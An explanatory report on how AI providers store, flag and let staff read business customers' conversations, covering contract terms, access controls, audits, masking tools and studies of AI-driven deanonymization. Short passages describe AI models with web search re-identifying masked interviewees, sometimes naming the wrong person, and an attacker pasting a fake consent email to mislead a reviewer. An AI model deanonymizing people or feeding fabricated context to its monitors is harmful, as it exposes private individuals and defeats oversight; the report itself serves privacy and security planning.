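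The dispute has pushed OpenAI towards reporting more. In March, Canada's AI minister asked it to look again at every message it had flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). The justice minister threatened legislation if the company didn't change quickly (BetaKit, *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*). OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, but gave no baseline for comparison (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). Judging the policy would require knowing how many conversations people read to produce those referrals, and how many of those referrals the police thought were real threats. OpenAI plans to begin publishing safety reports in early 2027.

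A company that reads a threat and doesn't report it can face dozens of lawsuits if somebody dies. It will probably suffer much less if it reports an innocent person, even though that person may get a frightening visit from armed police. Providers therefore have good reason to lower their thresholds, which usually means that people read more conversations. Eight deaths are a strong argument for accepting some mistaken referrals, but they don't show how many to accept.

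The law gives providers only partial guidance. In the United States, people generally have no duty to warn others about a stranger's plans. California's Supreme Court made an exception in 1976 for therapists whose patients threaten someone, and the Tumbler Ridge cases may show whether a company that has reviewed an account owes a similar duty. US law does require online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know about it. In the EU, hosting services must inform the authorities when they learn of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, but it is unclear whether an AI assistant counts as a hosting service. These reporting duties depend on what the provider knows, so reading a conversation can create an obligation to report it.

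### How business documents differ

The Siri contractors heard a few seconds at a time, and a moderator may need only a moment to recognise a beheading. The analyst's session is a few hundred pages long. A reviewer would need six hours to read 300 pages, at 300 words a page and 250 words a minute. Someone with ten minutes for each flag will read the flagged passage and skim the rest, and could easily miss the email that explains why the break-in report exists. A provider that sets quotas like those used in content moderation should expect many wrong verdicts.

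Many business documents also take expertise to judge. A moderator with a few weeks' training may not know whether a dose of morphine is dangerous or normal for a dying patient, or whether a chain of payments between subsidiaries is fraud or ordinary tax planning. A nurse or an accountant would know, but expert reviewers are expensive and better able to profit from what they read. The provider should send these cases to experts, but check whether they have investments or former employers in the industry they review.

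Many people appear in business documents because someone owed them care or confidentiality. This matters most when a reviewer finds a threat. Suppose a psychiatrist at the hospital group uses the assistant to write up a session in which a patient threatened his brother, and a classifier flags the notes. The psychiatrist may already have assessed the danger, changed the patient's treatment and warned the brother, but the provider's reviewer sees only the threat. If the reviewer calls the police, this could undo the treatment, and the patient might never speak openly to a doctor again. A defence lawyer's notes raise a similar problem, because the lawyer must normally keep a client's confession to a past crime secret.

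Business customers have an advantage over ChatGPT's consumer users because the provider can call someone other than the police. The hospital group should give its provider a number that a senior clinician answers at any hour. It should ask the provider to call that number before reporting a threat, unless the law requires a report, the clinician might be involved, or there is no time. If nobody answers within a few minutes and a life seems to be at risk, the provider should call the police.

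None of this protects material that employees put into personal accounts. The Stack quotes Alastair Paterson, who runs the security company Harmonic, as seeing "a huge amount of inadvertent personal account use" even at organisations with enterprise licences. If the psychiatrist pasted the same notes into a personal ChatGPT account, OpenAI's consumer rules would apply. OpenAI's reviewers would have no reason to call the hospital, which might first hear about the notes from the police.

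## Checking who at the provider may read, and how access is limited

Under a business contract, the hospital group can find out in advance who may read its flagged conversations. Who may read them depends on the model, the company that hosts it, and sometimes a contract the group signed before it bought any AI. Providers often revise their terms, so someone has to check the current terms for the exact service in use and confirm that the group's settings match.

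### Current terms at five providers

The table below draws on the published terms of Microsoft, Google Cloud, AWS, OpenAI and Anthropic. It covers what they keep to look for abuse, and leaves out content that customers store deliberately, such as saved conversations.

| Service and date of terms | What the provider keeps | For how long | Who may read it | Can the customer opt out? | What continues after the opt-out |
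|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Foundry, models hosted by Microsoft (Oct 2025) | Flagged prompts and replies selected for human review | No period given | Microsoft employees | Yes, with approval | Automated checks, without storage |
| Google Cloud, ordinary Google models (Nov 2026) | Flagged prompts | Up to 90 days | Google employees | Automatic with a master agreement | Probably automated checks |
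| Google Cloud, "Google Frontier Models" (Nov 2026) | Prompts and replies | Up to 30 days | Google employees, if flagged | From human review only, with a master agreement | Storage and automated checks |
| Google Cloud, "Advanced AI" from other companies (Nov 2026) | All prompts and replies | Up to 30 days | Google employees, and possibly Anthropic | Only if the model's maker approves zero retention | Not stated |
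| Amazon Bedrock, OpenAI's closed models (Nov 2026) | Flagged traffic | Up to 30 days | No human review mentioned | Eligible customers can ask for zero retention | Review of suspected child-abuse images |
| Amazon Bedrock, Claude Fable (Nov 2026) | All traffic | Up to 30 days | AWS reviewers | Eligible customers, until 31 December 2026 | Review of suspected child-abuse images |
| OpenAI API (Nov 2026) | Logs of all use, which may include prompts and replies | Up to 30 days, or longer to prevent harm | OpenAI employees and contractors | Yes, with approval | Review of suspected child-abuse images |
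| Anthropic, covered models bought directly (Nov 2026) | All prompts and replies | At least 30 days, and up to two years if flagged | Approved Anthropic reviewers | Eligible customers, temporarily | Live checks and their results |

The Microsoft row covers only models that Microsoft hosts itself, including OpenAI's. Foundry also offers Claude, but according to an answer on Microsoft's question-and-answer site, Anthropic runs Claude on infrastructure it manages and acts as the data processor. If a developer switched one of the hospital group's applications from GPT to Claude, the reviewers would therefore be Anthropic's employees instead of Microsoft's. Microsoft's commitment to use reviewers in the European Economic Area would no longer apply, and the analyst would see no difference in the application.

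On its abuse-detection page, AWS limits human review of Fable traffic to what a classifier has flagged, but its data-retention page allows AWS to review content "on any request". The second phrase may only mean that any request could be flagged, but customers should get the narrower version in writing. AWS's promise of "no human access" to inputs and outputs no longer holds for Fable, though buyers can still find it in the support article *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*.

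### How the contract decides at Google

Google divides models into three tiers. In the tier for ordinary Google models, which includes most versions of Gemini, Google logs a customer's prompts only when a classifier detects something suspicious that needs investigating. Google employees may then read those prompts. This logging applies only to customers who accepted Google Cloud's standard online terms. Customers with a negotiated Cloud Master Agreement are exempt by default.

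Suppose two clinics use the same Gemini model, and a nurse at each asks what dose of a sedative would be fatal. If a classifier flags both questions, Google may store and read the one from the small clinic that signed up online, but not the one from the clinic with a master agreement. The clinics present the same risk but differ in bargaining power, and the small clinic may not know that a better contract exists.

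The "Google Frontier Models" tier currently contains one model, a version of Gemini 4 with looser limits on cybersecurity work. In this tier, a master agreement still prevents human review, but not the 30-day storage.

The "Advanced AI" tier covers powerful models from other companies, including all versions of Claude Mythos and Fable and OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna. Customers must accept Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* before using them. The addendum lets Google store all prompts and responses outside the customer's account for up to 30 days, with human review "as necessary". It overrides the customer's earlier choices and any conflicting terms elsewhere in the agreement. A hospital group that relied on its master agreement to keep Google's staff out would lose that protection when it started using Fable.

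The addendum takes effect separately for each project, and anyone with the right permission can accept it through Google's console. That permission comes with a standard administrator role, so an engineer with that role who wants to try a new model could agree to human review on the company's behalf. Google suggests restricting the permission or blocking these models altogether, and the group should do one or the other before anyone tries them.

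The addendum also describes the storage and review as the customer's instruction to Google. This wording helps Google present itself as a processor under the GDPR, although customers can't use the model without giving that instruction. The terms have improved in other respects. An earlier version of Google Cloud's addendum allowed 60 days of storage, and Google now promises 30 days' notice before it moves a generally available feature into this tier.

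### Opting out, and checking that it worked

Microsoft offers an opt-out, called modified abuse monitoring, to customers who handle highly confidential data or who conclude that they have no right to let Microsoft employees read that data. Customers have to apply and meet extra eligibility criteria. Once Microsoft approves them, it stops storing their prompts and responses for abuse monitoring, and its employees stop reading them. AI models may still check each exchange as it happens.

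The opt-out is conditional. If the automated checks point to severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may limit the customer's access, and it may ask the customer to turn human review back on to avoid further limits. One report on a break-in is unlikely to lead to this. But if the hospital group's security team tests its own systems every week with the assistant's help, the checks could find a pattern, and the group might have to choose between allowing human review and facing further limits on its access.

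To confirm that storage is off, an administrator opens the Foundry resource's overview page in the Azure portal, clicks "JSON View", and looks in the list of capabilities for an entry called ContentLogging with the value "false". The entry is missing when Microsoft is storing content, so an auditor who searches for "true" will never find it and could wrongly conclude that storage is off. The administrator should repeat the check for every Azure subscription, because Microsoft's approval covers only particular ones. The setting confirms only that Microsoft has switched off storage for human review, and the automated checks may still be running.

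Other providers have their own places to look:

| Provider | Where to look | What shows that the opt-out is active |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Foundry | JSON view of each resource | ContentLogging is "false" |
| OpenAI API | Data Retention tab, for the organisation and for each project | "Zero Data Retention" or "Modified Abuse Monitoring" |
| Amazon Bedrock | The modes that each model allows | The list includes "none" |
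| Anthropic API | Privacy Controls for each workspace | Retention is off |

On AWS Bedrock, the setting "none" means zero retention, but at OpenAI, choosing "None" for a project turns the privacy controls off, so ordinary 30-day logging resumes for that project. A developer who moves from Bedrock to OpenAI could turn logging on while trying to turn it off.

Bedrock's retention setting applies separately in each AWS region, and a region that nobody has configured uses each model's default. The hospital group could choose zero retention in Ireland and forget to set it in Frankfurt. If the group lets AWS spread requests across regions, AWS stores any retained content in the region that processed the request, which may not be the one the group's lawyers assessed.

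On the other hand, Bedrock makes it hard to lose zero retention by accident. If a customer has chosen it and calls a model that requires storage, AWS blocks the request and returns an error. AWS also publishes a sample policy that a company can apply to all its accounts. The policy permits storage for automated checks but forbids any setting that allows human review, so nobody in the company can use Fable on Bedrock without an exemption. For a company that has decided against human review, a technical block like this is much more reliable than a memo to developers.

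A customer that opts out must still answer AWS's questions about suspected abuse. AWS emails these questions to the address on the customer's account, and may suspend a customer that doesn't reply. If that address belongs to an engineer who has left, the hospital group could lose its assistant without knowing that AWS had asked anything.

### What providers keep despite an opt-out

Even under ZDR, OpenAI scans the images and files that customers submit for child sexual abuse material, and keeps any suspicious image for a person to review. AWS may also store a flagged image, review it to decide whether it is abuse material, and report it to the US clearing house for such cases. OpenAI says it makes this exception because it has a legal duty to report this material. But that duty doesn't require companies to search for it, so the scanning is partly their own choice.

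Few customers would object to that choice, but it creates a problem for hospitals. Paediatricians photograph bruises, burns and rashes, sometimes on parts of the body that will lead a classifier to flag the picture, and child-protection teams photograph injuries that may come from abuse. If a hospital sent these pictures to an assistant under ZDR, a stranger could still look at them and the police could ask to speak to the doctor. The hospital group should keep clinical photographs of children out of general-purpose assistants. If it can't, it should mention this exception in its impact assessment and record why each picture was taken.

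Providers may also keep content longer than their stated period. OpenAI can hold abuse logs beyond 30 days when this is "reasonably necessary to protect our services or any third party from harm". Google and AWS promise to keep content for "up to" 30 days on the models that require storage, whereas Anthropic describes 30 days as a minimum. None of these periods covers a flag that a reviewer has cleared, so the hospital group still needs a separate promise of early deletion.

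Some providers keep records about a conversation after discarding its text. Anthropic, for example, retains the results of its safety classifiers even under zero data retention (ZDR) agreements. These results reveal far less than the text, but they may still be sensitive. A record that someone at a law firm triggered a self-harm category on a particular evening could identify the employee to colleagues who knew who was working late.

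Private Retention is OpenAI's encrypted fallback for customers who lose ZDR on a particular model. Besides flagged content, OpenAI may keep a sample of other requests for automated review, so innocent conversations can be stored by chance.

The opt-outs can end. Anthropic may withdraw its temporary ZDR for Fable, including in response to misuse. On Bedrock, the exemption lasts until 31 December 2026, after which AWS will store all Fable traffic from these customers for up to 30 days. AWS expects that they will be able to use their own storage and encryption keys under Anthropic's customer-held monitoring, but a company that has made no arrangements by 31 December should be ready to stop sending confidential work to Fable the next day.

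### Whether Anthropic receives data from cloud customers

According to Anthropic's retention page for covered models, data retained through Amazon Bedrock "stays in AWS" and data retained through Google Cloud "stays in GCP". Both cloud providers have published the opposite at some point. Where the data goes could determine whether a bank or hospital needs a contract with Anthropic, a new transfer assessment, or a notice to its own customers.

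From the day Fable 5 launched, AWS and Anthropic contradicted each other about where customer data would go. AWS warned in June that data would leave its security boundary, and in its technical documentation it also described sharing prompts and responses with Anthropic. On a help page from the same month, Anthropic told customers that retained data would stay in their AWS environment. A customer who read only one of these pages could have been seriously misinformed.

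AWS's current documentation, dated 23 November, like Anthropic's, says that the data stays in AWS. It doesn't say when the terms changed or whether Anthropic received any customers' content before then. Anyone who used Fable on Bedrock in the summer should ask both companies about this, and whether Anthropic still holds any flagged sessions.

To use Fable in June, those early customers had to choose `provider_data_share`, which authorises AWS to pass their content to the model's maker. AWS no longer acts on the setting, but the authorisation remains in place. If AWS resumed sharing, it might treat these customers as having already agreed. Switching to the newer `aws_review` setting removes that risk and keeps Fable available.

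The conflict is unresolved at Google. On 23 November, Google's page still required customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to enable sharing with Anthropic. The 29 November version of Google Cloud's *Log and share requests and responses* adds that Google sends the logs to the model's maker in real time while the feature is on. Anthropic may mean only that Google's stored copy stays where it is while a second copy goes to Anthropic, or Google's pages may be out of date. Google's list of models that support sharing includes Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 but not Fable 5.1 or 5.2, so the newer models may work differently.

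Until the companies clear this up, a customer should assume that Anthropic receives what it sends to Fable 5 on Google Cloud. An administrator can check by requesting the model's configuration from Google's system. If the field `dataSharingEnabledProvider` is set to "ANTHROPIC", sharing is on. If the field is missing or set to "MODEL_PROVIDER_UNSPECIFIED", sharing is off. An error saying that no configuration exists means nobody has turned sharing on. Google also lets a company block sharing across all its projects, though Fable 5 might then not run. For Fable 5.1 and 5.2, the group should get a written answer from Google.

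### What each access control stops

If a provider keeps content and may read it, the remaining protection comes from controls on its reviewers. Microsoft and Anthropic have published the most about their controls. Each control prevents only some kinds of misuse, so a customer needs to know which ones work together.

Microsoft's reviewers look up individual exchanges by request ID, the number assigned to each call to the model, and only when the monitoring system has flagged the content or linked it to a suspicious pattern. A reviewer therefore can't search for the word "acquisition" or browse everything a particular hospital sent. This control would have made it much harder for the Ring employee who looked for cameras named "Master Bedroom" to find them. But it doesn't limit what the reviewer sees inside a request, which may contain most of a long session.

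Before each lookup, a Microsoft team manager has to approve temporary access. Because of this just-in-time approval, reviewers don't have continuous access to customers' content, and a stolen reviewer password isn't enough to read it. The protection depends on managers considering each request, and a manager who approves forty in one morning has probably not considered any of them. The hospital group could ask how long each approval lasts and how many requests managers refused last year, since a total of zero may mean the approval step is a formality.

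Microsoft also requires its reviewers to work on locked-down computers, which it calls Secure Access Workstations. Such machines typically block personal email, unapproved software and USB drives, which makes it harder for malware to reach the content or for a reviewer to take a file. They can't stop a reviewer from photographing the screen or remembering what was on it. This is a serious weakness for the hospital group, because the most valuable secret in the analyst's thread is a single number, the price the group is willing to pay.

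A ban on exporting content has the same weakness, but it prevents a reviewer from taking a spreadsheet of 3,000 patients. In June 2026, Anthropic told customers that its review tool "prevents export, copying, or downloading". The later version of the page omits that phrase. Anthropic may have kept the restriction and shortened the text, but customers who relied on it should ask for it in their contracts.

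The same revision also loosened Anthropic's promise about when its employees may read conversations. The June version barred them from reading a conversation unless a system had flagged it for "potential serious harm" or the customer had asked in writing. The later version allows human review only through a "controlled access path", and gives a flag for potential harm as one example. Anthropic needs some flexibility, since an investigation of a stolen key may lead to sessions that no classifier flagged. But customers can no longer tell from the page what else can lead to human review.

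Anthropic logs every access, and reviewers can't suppress or modify the log. A dishonest reviewer therefore can't hide what they opened, and most people behave better when they know this. But the log doesn't stop anyone from reading, and it reveals misuse only if someone compares its entries with the flags that were supposed to justify them. Ring failed partly in this way, because its managers learned of the spying from colleagues instead of from their own records.

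Regional staffing solves a legal problem more than a security one. Microsoft uses European reviewers for European deployments, so a routine review shouldn't send the group's conversations to another part of the world. But a reviewer's location doesn't make them more honest, and it doesn't protect Microsoft's American parent company from US court orders. Google promises to keep its Advanced AI logs in the customer's chosen region but doesn't state in these terms where its reviewers work.

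These controls are strongest together. Lookup by ID limits what a reviewer can find, temporary approval limits when they can look, and the log lets someone else check what they opened. None of them helps if a reviewer opens the analyst's session for a legitimate reason and then tells a friend who trades shares what it says.

### What a customer-managed key covers

A customer-managed key is an encryption key that the customer controls and can withdraw. If the hospital group lost trust in its provider, it could withdraw the key and make the stored conversations unreadable. While the key is active, however, the provider's systems can still decrypt the content to process it, so the key doesn't by itself prevent human review.

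A customer-managed key also may not cover the content that reviewers read. Google Cloud states that these keys don't encrypt its abuse-monitoring logs in any of its three tiers. If the hospital group withdrew its key, Google could still read flagged prompts for up to 90 days on an ordinary Gemini model, or all the group's Fable traffic for up to 30 days. The group's security team could wrongly believe that the key protected all its data, including this most sensitive part.

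At Anthropic, the customer's key does cover retained conversations, with an exception. Anthropic's *Access Transparency* explains that in rare cases, such as when a safety review confirms severely harmful content, the company re-encrypts the content outside the customer's key so that an investigation can continue. Otherwise, a criminal who had taken over the hospital group's account could withdraw the key and destroy the evidence. Anthropic reports each case to the customer, so the group can at least object.

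Customers can't rely on the key's log to find out when a person reads their data. Anthropic's systems hold a key in memory for short periods, so a reviewer may open a conversation without adding an entry to that log.

### Access logs that customers can see

Anthropic's Access Transparency is a better source for that purpose. When a reviewer views covered content, the customer receives a log entry with the time, the reviewer's team, a reason code and the message ID. Only two reason codes apply to viewing, one for safety reviews and one for incidents affecting the customer. The hospital group would normally never learn that a reviewer had opened the analyst's session and cleared it. With this log, it would find out and could ask Anthropic to delete the flagged copy.

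The group can make sense of an entry only if it has stored the message IDs alongside the names of the employees and applications that made the requests. Otherwise it will know that someone read a message but not which message. Entries can also arrive up to two business days after the event, so the group can ask questions afterward but can't stop a reviewer who shouldn't be looking.

The log covers requests through Anthropic's API and from Claude Code when developers use an API key. It doesn't cover employees' ordinary seats in the Claude app, Claude on Bedrock, Google Cloud or Foundry, or files and batch jobs. If the analyst had used the Claude app, a reviewer could have read the whole session without creating an entry, so an empty log is reassuring only about the services it covers. Customers also have to request access, and coverage is reliable only from the date Anthropic enables it.

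Anthropic doesn't reveal which employee viewed the content. This protects reviewers from harassment, a reasonable aim, but it also hides repeated viewing by one person, which mattered in the Ring case. If the group sees 40 entries in a month, it can't tell whether many people each handled a routine flag or one person kept returning to the same deal. Anthropic could fix this by giving each reviewer a random code that stays the same across entries. A bank that must list everyone with inside information could then record the code, and ask for the name if regulators investigated.

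Customers can also verify part of the log. In a beta feature, Anthropic commits each entry to a signed record that it can only add to, and customers can check the record with their own software. If Anthropic later changed or removed an entry, the check would fail. But the check can't confirm that Anthropic logged every viewing. Anthropic states that its internal tools create an entry automatically for each one, but if someone built a new tool and forgot this step, the log would pass the check even with entries missing. Only someone with access to Anthropic's systems could test for missing entries.

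Google offers logs of this kind for its cloud services. Google Cloud (2022) distinguishes ordinary audit logs, which record what the customer's own people do, from Access Transparency logs, which record what Google's staff do. Google applies Access Transparency to abuse-monitoring data for its ordinary models and for Advanced AI. Google Cloud's *Cloud provider access management documentation* also lists Access Approval and Key Access Justifications, which give customers progressively more control. Google's abuse-monitoring page doesn't mention either. Key Access Justifications would be of little help, because the customer's key doesn't cover the abuse logs.

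A customer might want to approve each review in advance, as the name Access Approval suggests. Providers can fairly object that an attacker who controls an account would refuse every request. A reasonable compromise is for the provider to ask a named contact first, and to proceed without approval only if it suspects the contact or if waiting could lead to someone being harmed.

### What to ask a provider, and what evidence to accept

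A sales representative can answer most questions about human review with "access is strictly limited". The hospital group should ask questions that require specific answers and agree beforehand on what would count as proof.

| Question | Useful evidence |
|---|---|
| Whose employees or contractors may read our flagged content, for this model on this cloud? | A contract clause that names the companies |
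| What can you keep after we opt out, and when do you delete a cleared flag? | A complete list of exceptions, with a deletion date for each |
| How many of our conversations did people open last year, and how many of those had no flag? | A count from the access log, with reasons |
| Who approves access, for how long, and how often do they refuse? | Approval records with customers' details removed |
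| Can reviewers copy, export or search our content? | A demonstration of the review tool on an invented conversation |
| Where do reviewers work, including at night and on weekends? | A list of locations, and a promise to announce changes |
| Does our encryption key cover the abuse logs? | A written answer for each product we use |
| How much notice will you give before changing any of this? | A minimum period in the contract |

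The best evidence would come from a test. With the provider's agreement, the group could submit an invented conversation designed to trigger a flag, such as a break-in report about a fictional hospital. It could then check whether the viewing appeared in its access log, how long the entry took to appear, and whether the provider deleted the copy on time. Without the provider's agreement, the test would look like misuse and might get the account suspended.

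Providers will often offer an independent audit instead. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* refers to SOC 2 Type 2 and several ISO certifications, including ISO 27001. In a SOC 2 Type 2 audit, an accounting firm checks whether a company's stated controls worked over a period, usually several months to a year. If one of those controls requires a manager to approve every reading of customer content, the auditor might select 25 readings and look for the approvals. An ISO 27001 certificate confirms that a company has a system for managing security risks, but gives customers less detail about whether any particular control worked.

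Such an audit can show that approvals existed, but not that the manager was right to give them. Auditors don't normally judge whether the classifier should have flagged the analyst, whether the reviewer reached the correct verdict, or whether a summary would have been enough. They test the controls on the company's list, which may not include the tool that reviewers use. The report may also exclude subcontractors, including any who read the conversations.

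Anthropic's 30-day rule took effect in June 2026, so an audit period that ended in March would not have covered the storage and review of Fable conversations. The group should ask for the full report, not just the certificate, and look for the review tool by name, the services and dates the auditor covered, and the controls that failed. If the report doesn't mention human review, the group can ask the provider to include it next time.

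An audit of the provider also does not cover the customer's mistakes. AWS's *Security, Guardrails, and Observability in Amazon Bedrock* explains that outside auditors test the security of AWS's infrastructure, while customers are responsible for how they use it. If one of the hospital group's engineers has switched on a setting that permits human review, AWS can pass every audit and still be entitled to read the analyst's emails. The group should check its settings at least every quarter and whenever it adopts a new model.

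## Reducing what a reviewer sees

A reviewer with a good reason to open the analyst's session can read the purchase price, even if the provider carefully logs the access. Providers can reduce this exposure in two ways. Masking hides selected details in a flagged conversation before a person reads it to judge a particular customer. With grouping, software summarises thousands of conversations together, so staff can learn how people use a model and decide where to look without reading any of them.

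### How a detection model masks text

Older masking tools search for fixed patterns, such as the 16 digits of a card number, so they often miss a name in the middle of a sentence. In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small model that also uses the surrounding words. Anyone can download it and run it on their own machine, so the text doesn't have to go to another company for masking. In its announcement, OpenAI says it uses a fine-tuned version in its own "privacy-preserving workflows", but doesn't specify whether these include human review.

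According to its model card (OpenAI, 2026), Privacy Filter splits a text into tokens (words or parts of words) and estimates which of 33 labels fits each one. One label means there is nothing to hide. The other 32 combine eight kinds of detail with four positions (the beginning, middle or end of a detail, or the whole of a one-token detail). The eight kinds are private people's names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses and dates, plus account numbers and secrets such as passwords. In "Ben Morgan lives at 12 3rd St.", "Ben" should get the label for the beginning of a name and "Morgan" the label for the end of one.

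A second step picks the most likely sequence of labels for the whole text and rules out impossible ones, such as a name that ends before it begins. Users can adjust this step to mask more, which hides more harmless text, or to mask less, which exposes more private details. Finally, the software replaces each detail with a placeholder.

Test results depend heavily on the kind of text. The table combines OpenAI's own tests with those in *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (Uppala, 2026), which tested the model on 32 datasets.

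| Text | Tester | Private details found | Masks that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented texts in six languages | OpenAI | 98% | 94% |
| Passwords and keys in software code | OpenAI | 97% | 75% |
| Invented medical consultations | Uppala | 82% | 32% |
| Invented legal questions | Uppala | 81% | 31% |

The last column understates how well the model did in the medical and legal tests because, as OpenAI points out, this dataset counts only details about the person asking the question, so masking a doctor's name counts as a mistake. The share of details found is more worrying. If a file contains 1,000 private details, a model that finds 98% of them leaves 20 visible, and one that finds 82% leaves 180. Uppala counted a detail as found only if the model marked its exact start and end, so some of the 180 would be partly hidden.

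A hospital could improve on this by training the model further. When OpenAI fine-tuned Privacy Filter on a tenth of that dataset's training examples, its combined score for accuracy and completeness rose from about 54% to 96%. Some of the gain probably came from learning the dataset's odd labelling rules, so the improvement might be smaller on real records. A provider could also use a much larger model. GPT-4o, an older one, found 95% of the details in Uppala's medical test. It would be too expensive to run on every conversation, but not on the few that a person reviews.

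Privacy Filter also depends on nearby clues to identify personal details. When OpenAI put a phrase like "my home landline number" just before a phone number, the model found 92% of the numbers. It found 57% when the phrase came afterwards and 32% when there was no phrase. It found only 41% of addresses, even with the phrase first. This could be a problem for the malpractice spreadsheet, because a phone number in row 300 is far from the column heading that labels it.

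Even a low error rate can expose a name that recurs. If a patient's name appears 20 times and the model misses 2% of mentions at random, the reviewer has about a one-in-three chance of seeing it at least once. Software can prevent most of these leaks by searching the whole file for every name the model has found. That doesn't help with names the model never recognises, and OpenAI warns that the model may miss uncommon names and names that follow regional customs.

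Uppala's low scores for other alphabets, about 4% for Persian and 3% for Ukrainian, may overstate the problem because they come from encyclopaedia-style text. Many of the names in such text presumably belong to public figures, whom Privacy Filter is meant to leave unmasked. In OpenAI's own tests, the model found 86% of private details in Arabic and 89% in Russian. A hospital with patients from many countries should test the model on invented records containing the kinds of names its patients have.

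Masking too much is also a problem. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) notes that detectors with high benchmark scores can still mark a lot of harmless text in ordinary traffic. OpenAI warns that excess masking in medical and legal work can remove context that a reviewer needs.

### A merger email with every name removed

Suppose the analyst's session includes this invented email:

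> Aoife, the board will go to €212 million for Tarrowmore Clinics. Declan Walsh wants to announce before the Galway branch reopens on 9 March, and he won't sell the fourteen fertility clinics separately. His IT director has agreed to the security test, so ask Hallorby to start with the booking server. Niamh

Privacy Filter would probably mask Aoife, Declan Walsh and Niamh. It has no label for companies, prices or the terms of a deal, so it would leave "Tarrowmore Clinics" and "€212 million" in place. Suppose the provider therefore adds a tool that also masks companies and places:

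> PERSON, the board will go to €212 million for COMPANY. PERSON wants to announce before the PLACE branch reopens on 9 March, and he won't sell the fourteen fertility clinics separately. His IT director has agreed to the security test, so ask COMPANY to start with the booking server. PERSON

Every name is gone, but a reader could still identify the deal in a few minutes. Few chains own exactly fourteen fertility clinics, and the local news may have reported which one has a branch reopening on 9 March. The reader would then know the target and the maximum price.

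The masked version is also worse for judging the flag. The reviewer wants to know whether the commands in the break-in report were part of a test that the owner of the servers had agreed to. With every company reduced to the same placeholder, the reviewer can't tell the clinic chain from the security firm. A better tool would start from what the reviewer needs:

| Detail | Helps identify the deal | What the reviewer needs |
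|---|---|---|
| People and companies | Yes | A consistent label for each, such as COMPANY A |
| €212 million | A little, and it is a secret in itself | Nothing |
| Fourteen fertility clinics | Yes | Nothing |
| 9 March and the reopening | Yes | At most, the order of events |
| The IT director's agreement | No | The whole sentence |
| The booking server | A little | Whether it belongs to the company that agreed |

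With consistent labels, the reviewer could see that COMPANY A agreed to a test and that COMPANY B carried it out. If the commands were aimed at a server belonging to COMPANY C, which had not agreed to the test, the reviewer would have good reason to worry. To show this, the tool would have to recognise that a numerical network address in the report belongs to the company in the email, but none of Privacy Filter's eight labels records who owns a server.

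The tool should let the reviewer uncover one detail at a time, giving a reason for each. It should mask a copy rather than the original, because investigators may need the exact text if the suspicion turns out to be right. The original therefore remains as exposed to theft and court orders as before.

A reviewer also can't tell from a masked email whether it is genuine. An attacker could paste a made-up message into the session saying that an IT director had consented, and the reviewer would have no names to check it against.

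### Finding people from what is left

Identifying someone from a masked text used to take a patient human researcher. AI models with web search now do much of this work well.

In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) tested whether AI models could identify people from interviews after names and other direct identifiers were removed. They used 822 invented interviews about people's use of AI at work, each based on a real person who had discussed their own identity on Reddit. The five best setups each identified about 48% of the people.

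To test defences, Wen and Li took 143 interviews that at least one model had already solved, and changed the text further:

| Change to the text | People identified, on average |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original removal of identifiers | 75% |
| Presidio, Microsoft's masking tool, masks remaining names | 62% |
| Presidio masks names, then a model rewords the text | 46% |
| A specially trained model finds and removes revealing phrases | 35% |
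| A model replaces true details with false ones | 34% |

After Presidio masked the text, at least one model could still identify 85.3% of the people from ordinary phrases, such as a job description combined with a project and a length of time. The example of the fourteen fertility clinics works the same way.

The two strongest changes to the text, adding false details and removing revealing phrases, both pose problems for human review. False details would make the reviewer judge events that never happened, and they failed to mislead several of the models, which treated the contradictions as errors in the transcript. Removing revealing phrases is more promising. Wen and Li trained a small model to do this using records of earlier identification attempts, and it had to remove less than 3% of the text. But nobody has tested whether a reviewer could still judge intent from what remained.

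These figures are too high for most people, because everyone in the test had published a lot about themselves. The rates are lower for real interviews. Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals after removing identifying details, and Wen and Li found likely matches for 43 of them, or 3.4%. They also describe two earlier studies that focused on scientists in the same collection, who are easy to find because they publish their work. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) identified 6 of 24 interviewees who had mentioned specific research projects, and *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) identified 9 of 33.

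Masking therefore protects a patient who has never appeared in the news better than it protects a surgeon or a chief executive. None of these studies tested business deals, but deals are probably among the easier things to identify, because more public information exists about companies than about most people.

The models also made mistakes that could hurt somebody else. In some cases, a model's search results included the right person but the model gave another answer. About four times in five, that answer was a specific, wrong person. A reviewer who used an assistant to identify who was behind a masked threat could send the police to a stranger.

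A provider should therefore protect masked text as carefully as the original, as EU law will usually require. It should not give web search to its reviewers or the AI models that check flags for them. Telling a model not to identify anyone is not enough. In Wen and Li's test, this instruction cut successful identifications to 22%, but in 37% of the cases where the model withheld a name, its searches had already found the right one.

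### How Clio groups conversations

Anthropic built a system called Clio to study conversations that no team could read one by one. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works. If it processed the analyst's session along with 100,000 others, the steps would be these:

1. Extraction: a small Claude model summarises each conversation in a sentence or two, under instructions to leave out names and other private details. The analyst's session might become "The user asked for a summary of documents about buying a healthcare business".
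2. Embedding: another model converts each summary into a list of 768 numbers. Summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. Clustering: an algorithm called k-means sorts the summaries into a chosen number of groups. It places a centre for each group, assigns every summary to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats.
4. Minimum group size: Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
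5. Description: a larger Claude model reads a sample of summaries from each group, and some from its neighbours, and writes a title and a two-sentence description.
6. Privacy audit: a model scores each description from 1 (identifies a person) to 5 (identifies nobody). Clio removes descriptions that contain private information.

Anthropic's analysts normally see only the titles and descriptions that survive. In 2024, a run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

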